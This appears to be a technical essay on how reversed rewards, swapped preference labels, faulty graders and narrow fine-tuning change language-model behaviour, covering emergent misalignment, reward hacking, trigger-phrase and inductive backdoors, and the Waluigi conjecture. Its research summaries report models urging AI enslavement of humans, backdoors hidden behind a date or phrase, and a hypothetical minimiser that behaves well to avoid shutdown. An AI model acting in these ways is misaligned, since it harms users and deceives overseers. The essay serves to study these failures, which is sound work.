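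The researchers write that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but that the same bug also flipped the penalty. This makes sense if "the reward" means R. Negating R reverses both r and the penalty, and negating the penalty again restores it, so training raises −r − β log(π/ρ). If "the reward" meant r, negating it alone would give fluent text, and negating the penalty as well would give nonsense, which is the reverse of what they report.

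That reading is an inference, though it is the only one of the three combinations that fits what the model wrote. OpenAI released code for these experiments, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports closely matching the original learning curves on the style tasks, but the paper doesn't print the faulty code.

It also means that the penalty meant to prevent gibberish made the accident worse. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, training drives a model towards the single string with the best score. With the score reversed, this would be the string the reward model happened to rate lowest, quite possibly a meaningless one. The working penalty kept GPT-2's output close to sentences that people might write, where a low score usually corresponds to something people mind. If a reward model were accurate for every possible string, the penalty would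 only limit how bad the reversed model's output became.

### How far the starting model limits the damage

Suppose that a model can continue an excerpt in only four ways. The numbers below are invented, apart from what follows from the formula.

| Continuation | Prior | Score | Intended, β = 1 | Reversed, β = 2 | Reversed, β = 1 | Reversed, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cheerful | 30% | 2 | 78.3% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
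| B. Neutral | 60% | 0 | 21.2% | 60.0% | 33.8% | 0.4% |
| C. Gloomy | 9.9% | −2 | 0.5% | 26.9% | 41.2% | 3.2% |
| D. Vile | 0.1% | −6 | 0.0001% | 2.0% | 22.7% | 96.4% |

The reversed column for β = 1 comes from multiplying each prior by exp(−r), which gives 0.041 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.732 for C and 0.403 for D. These add up to 1.776, so D's probability is 0.403 divided by 1.776, or 22.7%.

With a strong penalty, the reversed model's output is gloomier than the original's but seldom vile. At β = 1, the probability of continuation D rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in four, and at β = 0.5 the model writes almost nothing else. The change is abrupt because halving β squares the factor by which the reward multiplies the prior, raising it for D from about 400 to about 163,000. D becomes the most likely continuation once β falls below roughly 0.87.

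Whether the prior protects against a bad output therefore depends on how improbable the output is compared with how badly it scores. The reversed reward does not penalize terrible outputs, and the prior hardly limits those that are common in the starting model's text.

An output with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero, since zero times anything is zero. A language model gives every string some positive probability, so no string is strictly protected this way. In practice, reinforcement learning adjusts a model only in response to what the model writes, and a continuation with a prior probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never come up in two million samples from the starting model. But a network doesn't store its outputs in separate rows, as the table does. Training that makes C more likely may also make D more likely, and after enough small steps the model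 could write things it would never have written at first.

Divergence gives another way to measure the limit. If the starting model writes some kind of text with probability q, a model that writes only that kind must diverge from it by at least log(1/q). For D this is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. The target of 10 nats in the sentiment runs allows q to be as low as one in 22,000. The starting model had just trained on novels, so it presumably wrote explicit passages more often than that. If the faulty run had the usual target, the penalty could have worked as designed while the model wrote only explicit text.

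The formula describes the end point of training, and actual runs can stop well before it. In a test with a smaller version of GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward available at each level of divergence, and found that the model's reward was still significantly below that estimate after two million continuations. More training closed most of the gap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold. A short run therefore limits how far a reversed reward can move the model, in much the same way as a high β does.

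Repeated training removes this protection. If developers use the result of one round as the starting model for another with the same reversed reward, the exponents add. Two full rounds at β = 1 give the same optimum as one round at β = 0.5, so in the example D would go from 0.1% to 22.7% and then to 96.4%. With no penalty and unlimited training, the prior eventually rules out only the outputs to which it gives zero probability. Some current training uses a weak penalty or none, which makes the length of the run and the developers' checks more important.

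### Choosing the worst of several drafts

Showing users only the highest-scoring of n drafts is known as best-of-n sampling. Reversed scores would make it pick the worst draft, but the method has a firm limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that its divergence from the starting model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can never exceed log 2, but the expression keeps growing as the number of drafts increases.

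The bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it also applies when they are reversed. It is 1.8 nats for 16 drafts and 5.9 nats for 1,000. It doesn't reach the 10 nats of the sentiment runs until there are about 60,000 drafts.

In the four-way example, the user sees D whenever at least one draft is D. With 16 drafts, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, compared with 22.7% after reversed training at β = 1. With n drafts, selection can multiply an output's probability by at most n. Training has no such limit, because exp(−r/β) grows without bound as β shrinks.

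### A reward that nobody stored

Even without the reward model, Rafailov and colleagues show, one can recover a version of the reward from the tuned model and its starting model. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

r(y) = β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + β log Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely tuning made an output. In the intended column of the table, tuning raised A from 30% to 78.3%, and log(0.783/0.30) is 0.96. The same calculation gives −1.04 for B, −3.04 for C and −7.04 for D. These are the original scores of 2, 0, −2 and −6, each lowered by 1.04, which is log Z.

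The missing constant doesn't matter when comparing answers to the same prompt, but it can differ between prompts. Comparing the two models therefore shows which of two answers to the same prompt the tuning favoured, but not whether a good answer to one prompt scored higher than a good answer to another. Without β, the scale of the scores is also unknown.

Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), on this rearrangement. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model of human choices, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

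σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

A difference of 2 points gives a probability of 88%. Since only the difference matters, log Z cancels, and the implicit reward can replace r. DPO adjusts the language model until its implicit reward predicts the labellers' choices, so developers need neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In experiments on models with up to six billion weights, DPO did at least as well as the older methods.

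Sign errors are still possible with DPO. Negating r turns the 88% into 12%, as would happen if every labeller swapped "better" and "worse". The optimum of a DPO run with swapped labels is therefore ρ·exp(−r/β), the same as in the likely reading of the GPT-2 accident. A single mistake is enough to produce it, because the comparison with the starting model is part of the formula and there is no separate penalty to reverse.

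Negating the entire DPO loss has a different effect from swapping the labels. In normal training, and with swapped labels, the push from each pair of answers fades once the model ranks the pair as labelled. With a negated loss, the push grows as the ranking gets worse and never fades. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this fading could make a model degenerate, so a negated loss seems more likely to produce nonsense than fluent bad text.

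The implicit reward also makes it possible to define the reverse of a tuned model when no reward exists anywhere. Putting −β log(π/ρ) in place of r in the formula for the optimum gives probabilities proportional to

ρ(y)² / π(y)

For D, this is 0.001² divided by its tiny probability under the intended training. If we do the same for the other continuations and rescale the results to sum to 1, D's probability is again 22.7%. Someone with both models could approximate this reversed model by drawing many outputs from the starting model and weighting each by ρ/π, but they would need thousands of draws to see D more than a few times.

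So a quantity with a sign exists for a trained language model, but it differs from the V of the original argument. It scores pieces of text and covers only the tuning that separates the two models. In DPO, the starting model has usually already been fine-tuned on good answers, and a reversal would leave the effects of that stage in ρ. Calculating the quantity also requires both models, so flipping a bit in the tuned model's weights wouldn't negate it.

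The implicit reward also does not show that the network wants anything. Rafailov and colleagues' result means that any tuned model can be written as the optimum for some reward, given a positive β and a starting model that gives every output some probability. A model fine-tuned only on recipes would also have an implicit reward, which would be high for recipes. This is close to the objective that Hubinger and colleagues attribute to a bottle cap. It describes how tuning changed the model's behaviour, but leaves open whether the network represents any such quantity or uses it to choose what to write.

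## What reversed labels, rewards and gradients do in later experiments

The GPT-2 accident reversed the reward of one small model, which stayed fluent. Current training pipelines have more places where an error could reverse a label, reward or gradient. Researchers have since made many of these reversals on purpose, mostly to study noisy data rather than sign errors. Their results test the second premise, that a small change can reverse what a system pursues while leaving its competence intact.

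| Where the sign is | Normal effect | Effect when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Training favours the answer people preferred | Training favours the answer they rejected |
| Reward | Correct answers score higher | Wrong answers score higher |
| Grader's rubric | A grading model gives points for good features | It gives points for their absence |
| Advantage | Answers better than the average become more likely | They become less likely |
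| Gradient step | Each step lowers the loss | Each step raises it |

### Swapped preference labels

DPO's loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(z), where z is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Swapping the two answers replaces z with −z, and the slope of the loss with respect to z changes as follows:

correct label: σ(z) − 1

swapped label: σ(z)

When training starts, z is 0 and the slopes are −½ and +½, so the swapped pair pushes as hard as the correct one, but in the opposite direction. Once the model ranks the pair correctly with a probability of 90%, the correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.1, while a swapped one pushes back with 0.9. A mislabelled pair therefore pushes hardest against a model that has already learned the right answer.

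Swapping a preference label always changes the slope of the DPO loss by exactly 1. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this to defend against deliberate label swaps. In the simplified models they analyse, the effect of a swap on the gradient depends only on β and on how different the two answers are. Developers can therefore calculate it before training, without knowing which labels are wrong, and remove the pairs that could do the most damage, although this also removes some good data.

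Usually only some of the labels are wrong. If p is the true probability that people prefer the first answer and someone swaps a random fraction ε of the labels, the first answer wins in the data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). This formula comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, who let ε vary from pair to pair. For two answers whose true rewards differ by 2 points, it gives:

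| Labels swapped | First answer wins in the data | Difference in reward that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 12% | −2.0 |

In theory, randomly swapping labels weakens the preference, and reverses it only if more than half the labels are swapped. Real training is more fragile. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that a 10% increase in the swap rate can cut a model's win rate, the share of comparisons its answers win, by 30%. One likely reason is that a network first learns general patterns and later memorises individual examples, including mislabelled ones.

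Xu and colleagues' own method uses the answers' lengths, how predictable they are and how strongly the model already prefers one to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. If the estimate exceeds one half, the method can reverse the direction in which that pair trains the model. But it relies on what the model learns early in training, so it is unlikely to correct a dataset in which every label was swapped.

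### Reversing a single value

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse one value without changing others. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, achievement and benevolence, and wrote 594 statements that each endorse one of them. A language model wrote an opposing version of each statement. The researchers trained three models of seven or eight billion weights with DPO, swapping the preferred and rejected statements for one value and keeping the normal order for the other nine.

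To see whether this affected more than the statements, the researchers had the models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that cares less about security should be more inclined to side with the friend. On average, the probabilities moved towards the verdict expected after the reversal by 1.13 weighted percentage points for Falcon3 and 0.29 for Qwen3, but moved away from it by 3.59 for Llama 3.1.

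Fine-tuning the models on altered ratings was cruder but worked better. The researchers asked each model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated it, then fine-tuned it to answer 1 for statements about one value and give its usual ratings for the rest. On new statements, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. Tests of general knowledge and arithmetic showed no catastrophic loss of ability. The forum verdicts shifted by 5.1 points for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3.

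The models' ratings were therefore fairly separable, but their judgements did not change as reliably. Training down conformity lowered its ratings but moved judgements slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. When the researchers reworded the universalism statements to stress restraint rather than action, Qwen3's shift went from 14.6 to −11.8. In text-based games, models trained to value achievement less scored fewer points, as one would expect, but also committed fewer ethical violations.

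Even the successful version isn't quite a sign flip, because the lowest rating, 1, meant that a statement hardly ever motivates the model. That describes indifference, and a model that is indifferent to security doesn't seek out danger. The DPO version used opposing statements, so it was closer to a real reversal, but it barely changed the verdicts.

### Advantages with the wrong sign

Much current reinforcement learning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

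Negating every reward negates every advantage, so a complete flip of either has the same effect. But an error in a single reward can reverse several advantages. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.5, so training should discourage the first two and encourage the others. If the reward model gives the first answer 12 instead of 1, the average rises to 5.25. Training now encourages the worst answer and discourages the other three.

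Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that errors of this kind often cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. In their experiments, a large "gold" model stood in for human judges, and a smaller reward model learned from its choices. As ordinary training went on, the two models gave opposite signs to a growing share of advantages, and the smaller model's accuracy on the new answers fell towards 50%.

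Their remedy is to trust an advantage less if a small change to the reward model would reverse its sign. They calculate the smallest such change as

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the advantage, h is the list of numbers that the reward model's last layer receives for that answer, and h̄ is the average of those lists over the group. An answer that scores close to the average but looks very different from the rest of the group has a small Δ. Training then gives it little weight, or even a slightly negative one.

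On a Reddit summarisation task, the gold model scored a one-billion-weight model's summaries above human ones 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% after training with the remedy. On a test of general instructions, ordinary training lowered another small model's score from 37.8% to 26.9%, while training with the remedy raised it to 48.6%. The benefit was much smaller for some larger models, and the remedy didn't prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very weak.

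These results fit the assumption but don't prove it, since distrusting doubtful scores could also help if the main problem were the size of the errors. They also don't resemble a full sign flip. A reward model that is right half the time performs at chance, and it would have to be wrong more than half the time to train the opposite behaviour.

### Graders that are wrong more often than right

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens when such a check makes mistakes. They define

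J = (share of correct answers rewarded) − (share of wrong answers rewarded)

A perfect check has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0 and a fully reversed check has J = −1. In a simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/s) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and s is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. Its size affects only the speed.

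They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
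| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

In the last row, the check was only slightly worse than a coin toss, yet the model lost nearly all its ability to pass the tests. These runs had no KL penalty. According to Rad and colleagues' equations, with a penalty the share of wrong answers would settle between its starting level and 100%, and a weaker penalty would leave it closer to 100%.

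The model with a 0.16% pass rate might have been writing plausible programs with deliberate-looking faults, or it might have been writing rubbish. Rad and colleagues note that failing models may produce answers that run past the length limit, which would also count as failures. Since failing a test takes no skill, this experiment can't show that the model's competence survived.

A pass-or-fail reward also can't direct a model towards especially bad answers, because it counts a program that wipes the user's disk as no worse than one that lacks a closing bracket. With a negative J, training samples and reinforces the most common kind of wrong answer most often, so in the equations probability concentrates on whichever kind was most common at the start, which for most models would be an ordinary mistake.

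A rubric contains more detail, since it lists what a good answer should include. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports an experiment in which training on negated rubrics lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9. Incomplete rubrics did much less harm. Gupta and Joshi compare negated rubrics to a negative J and incomplete ones to a positive J below 1.

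Their survey also shows that the formula has limits. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although J was then 0.4 and, by the formula, learning should only have slowed. In another study, flipping whole groups of answers together did little harm at rates up to 15%, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

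### When wrong rewards help

Some models improve even when the reward is useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards by 21.4. The first version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from deliberately incorrect labels.

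Rewarding an incorrect label differs from negating the reward, because the check rewards only one particular wrong answer and gives zero to every other answer, including the correct one. J is still negative, since the check rewards some wrong answers and no correct ones, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts a decline. But if none of the model's answers to a question match the label, they all get zero and that question has no effect on training. The pressure towards wrong answers could therefore have been weak.

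Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in computer code that it never runs. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training on spurious rewards. They trace the increase to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that ignores further changes once a token's probability has moved by more than a set limit, for example 20%. With that limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, but it can hit the lower limit at 0.72. Clipping therefore restrains decreases in high-probability tokens more than increases, so random rewards end up strengthening what the model already tends to do.

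*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it finds that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and that models outside the Qwen family also improve. It attributes the gains to the model's strength, because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model is usually right.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the same study, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test Qwen couldn't have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

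Memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from slightly later, when its developers had begun to add more carefully chosen text. When the later version had generated the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

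In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. They conclude that the models already had unused abilities, and that even meaningless rewards could sometimes bring these out.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training. Gupta and Joshi report that the original gains largely vanished on a newer mathematics competition, and that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that OLMo's response depends heavily on the model's stage of training.

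A wrong reward doesn't necessarily produce the corresponding wrong behaviour, which matters for the sign-flip argument. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model that already has strong tendencies, and a weak or erratic signal may amplify them. Relying on this as protection would be rash, though, given how badly Qwen2.5-3B did after training with a J of only −0.1.

### Steps in the wrong direction

In machine unlearning, developers try to remove something a model has learned, such as the contents of a private document. The simplest method, gradient ascent, deliberately raises the model's loss on that document by repeating the pretraining procedure with every step reversed. It tends to ruin the model's writing in general as well as its memory of the document.

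A token to which the model gives probability q has a loss of −log q, which is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Normal training pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − q, so the push fades as the model learns. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with the same strength, which rises from 0.1 when q is 0.9 to 0.999 when q is 0.001, and approaches 1 as q falls further. Lowering the loss leads towards a model that predicts the text well, whereas raising it has no particular endpoint. The model uses the same weights for all other text, so these updates can affect that text too.

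Negative preference optimisation is a gentler method, which uses DPO's formula with a rejected answer and no preferred one. In effect, it multiplies the gradient-ascent push by

2π^β / (π^β + ρ^β)

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted text and ρ is the probability it gave at the start. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the beginning, 0.18 once the text has become ten times less likely and 0.02 once it has become a hundred times less likely. The model can still deteriorate, but much more slowly, because the method loses interest in text that the model has nearly stopped writing.

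Reversing the gradient step in reinforcement learning is also more destructive than reversing the reward. It turns any KL penalty into a bonus for strange text and disables clipping. Clipping limits how much one round of training can raise the probability of good answers or lower the probability of bad ones. A reversed step makes good answers less likely and bad ones more likely, and clipping limits neither change.

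Sign errors can also occur in a network's weights, but each weight contributes to many abilities, so flipping enough of them to matter generally breaks the network rather than inverting its aims.

### Opposites, breakdowns and small changes

Reversing the signals used to rank answers in training came closest to producing opposite behaviour. Training with a checker that was wrong more often than right, or with a negated rubric, drove scores far below their starting point, and DPO's formula implies that swapping every preference label should do the same. Reversing gradient steps or flipping weights mostly breaks the model. But reversing one value with DPO changed the models' judgements very little, and random or incorrect rewards improved some Qwen models' mathematics.

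Low scores alone don't establish the second premise, because a broken model also gets low scores. The GPT-2 accident is better evidence for it than any of these later experiments, because that model kept writing fluent text that people strongly disliked. But the reversal was in the training signal, and it took a whole training run to change the model's behaviour.

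## Models whose character turns bad after fine-tuning

In the GPT-2 accident, a model turned bad because a bug flipped the sign of a number. Since 2025, researchers have found that fine-tuning can also turn a well-behaved chatbot bad, even when every sign is correct. After they train it on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, it starts giving malicious answers about unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. It resembles the change of character in the classical argument, so it matters whether the new model is the opposite of the old one.

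### Three kinds of opposite

The opposite of a helpful chatbot could be the thought experiment's −V agent, which minimises human values. It could also be a persona with opposite traits, such as cruelty instead of kindness, or a model that has become indifferent to human values.

| Kind of opposite | Its answer when asked for a safe dose of a painkiller | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|
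| Minimiser of human values | Whatever does most harm in the long run, which may be the correct dose | An accurate ranking of outcomes, and an ability to plan |
| Persona with opposed traits | A dangerous dose, perhaps with a sneer | An idea of how cruel characters behave |
| Indifferent model | Whatever comes easily, right or wrong | Nothing in particular |

A minimiser that people could still switch off would have good reason to give the correct dose and wait. An openly malicious answer to a test question is therefore weak evidence of a capable minimiser and much better evidence of a persona.

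The opposed persona is hard to define exactly. If an assistant is kind, honest, careful and articulate, negating all four traits gives a character who is cruel, dishonest, careless and inarticulate, but fictional villains are usually careful and articulate. A forum essay, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, describes the opposed persona as a "human-intuitive opposite" rather than an exact one. Which traits change depends on what people write about villains.

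### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original almost never did. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice.

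In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the effect depends on what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it, not on the code alone.

The effect also differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse a directly harmful request while giving worse answers to open questions. In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues put security holes only in answers to prompts containing a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise.

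Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the main comparison on four models. They asked the same eight questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
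| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. But the two Qwen models also scored lower after training on good code, so some of their decline came from fine-tuning itself.

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips for dangerous sports. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) used answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. This suggests that part of the effect is the model forgetting its safety training, which comes late in development. Almost any further training may partly undo it.

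### Guessing who wrote the examples

Anthropic's persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) may explain why the stated purpose matters. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects one of them, the assistant. Fine-tuning on bad examples acts as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence could accumulate. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 99% to a careful assistant, 0.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that a careful assistant leaves an unmentioned security hole in 1% of its answers, a careless one in 20% and a malicious one in 90%. Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by the chance that it would produce the example, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

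| Insecure answers seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| 2 | 8% | 28% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

If the user has asked for insecure code to show to a class, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so the example doesn't change how probable each character is.

However, this calculation is too simple. It implies that after 6,000 examples the model would be certain that its assistant is malicious, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. A model that had simply swapped one character for another should give them more consistently.

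### Why the general change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice tends to become bad in general, rather than only giving bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), from the machine learning conference ICLR, investigates why. For comparison, the team trained a narrowly bad model by adding a KL penalty, here a cost for changing the model's answers in fields other than medicine. This model learned to give bad medical advice but otherwise behaved much as before, so a narrow solution exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it.

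They then compared the two solutions for efficiency and stability. To test efficiency, they scaled each learned change to different sizes and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The general change reached a lower loss than the narrow one at the same size. Gradient descent starts from the original model and takes small steps, so it tends to reach the change that lowers the loss more for its size.

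To test stability, the researchers added random noise to each change and measured how much worse the model then fitted the medical examples. The fit worsened more with the narrow change. They also took a model that had learned the narrow version, removed the KL penalty and continued training, and the model drifted towards the general version.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules, to see whether any would lead to a less harmful solution without an added penalty. No schedule clearly improved the model's general behaviour while fitting the training examples equally well. They tested only one model and dataset this way, and all their runs may have reached similar solutions. Still, the result is what one would expect if a model needs explicit pressure to confine what it learns to the fine-tuning topic.

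Yudkowsky measured how close a good design is to a bad one by the length of the change to the program. For trained networks like those in these experiments, the relevant measure is how far training has to move the weights. By that measure, a generally malicious assistant can be closer to the original than one that is malicious only about medicine.

How far a new behaviour spreads also depends on which character the developers were training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to show one of four habits, including flattery, cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins. They chose goblins because OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors in a "nerdy" persona, and the metaphors then appeared in other personas. Each model learned its habit under one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The further a prompt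 moved the model's internal activity from that of its usual assistant persona, the more the habit was confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

If malice spreads in the same way, an error would do the most damage in the main part of training, where the model responds in its usual persona. A similar error in training for a special role should spread less. This is an extrapolation, because none of the four habits was general malice.

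### The Terminator experiment

Emergent misalignment starts from bad examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues obtained a reversal from good ones.

In the film *The Terminator*, a machine travels back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance. In the sequel, the resistance reprograms a machine of the same type and sends it to protect the son. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the benevolent goals of the reprogrammed machine. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the machine in the first film.

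The researchers call this an inductive backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, the training data pair a trigger with the bad behaviour, and the model memorises the pair. Here the model had to infer both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had learned about the films. Each training example showed only a helpful robot, so checking the examples one by one would not have revealed the backdoor.

In the story, the reprogramming is close to a sign flip, but the language model did not get its new goals by negating the old ones. Negating the goal of protecting the boy gives the goal of harming him, whereas the killer of 1984 hunts his mother, because the boy hasn't been born yet. Negation would also apply in any year, but the model's change depended on a date that matters only because of the film. With a robot that had the same good goals but no famous double, the model would have had no such villain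 to switch to.

In another experiment in the same paper, a model made the same kind of inference without a reversal. After being trained to use outdated names for birds, it began to behave in other conversations as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. The Terminator's setting happened to include a killer, but in both experiments the model filled in the rest of a familiar setting from a few details.

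### The Waluigi conjecture

Users of early chatbots had already suspected something like this. The "Waluigi effect", a conjecture from 2023, is that training a language model to have a good property makes it easier to get the opposite property out of it. The name comes from Nintendo's games, in which Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of the amiable Luigi. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the effect as an observed phenomenon and proposes a formal model in which a network's behaviour combines the behaviour of several personas.

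Supporters of the conjecture argue that text that states a rule often goes on to describe someone breaking it, so a model told never to mention croissants may predict a scene about croissants. They add that stories tend to give a hero an enemy with the opposite traits. Their third argument, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's, is that it takes a great deal of information to specify what politeness or honesty is, but very little to specify whether a character has it. Once training has picked out the good character, flipping a few signs is therefore enough to produce the bad one.

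The boldest version of the Waluigi argument is that a long conversation will eventually settle on the bad character. A rude reply rules out Luigi, the polite character, but a polite reply could still come from Waluigi, his rude opposite, pretending to be Luigi.

A toy example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose Luigi is always polite, Waluigi is polite half the time, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Every polite reply doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after ten polite replies, Waluigi's probability is 1 in 1,025. The chance of a rude reply ever coming never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because there is a 50% chance that the character is Luigi.

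The argument does work for a model with a short memory. If the model can consider only the last ten replies, Waluigi's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, and the chance of a rude reply never falls below 1 in 2,050. Over thousands of replies, a rude reply becomes almost certain. With a memory of a hundred replies, though, Waluigi's probability can fall to about 1 in 10³⁰, and the danger almost disappears. Stories also contain good characters who only pretend to be bad, so a single rude reply doesn't necessarily show that the character is Waluigi.

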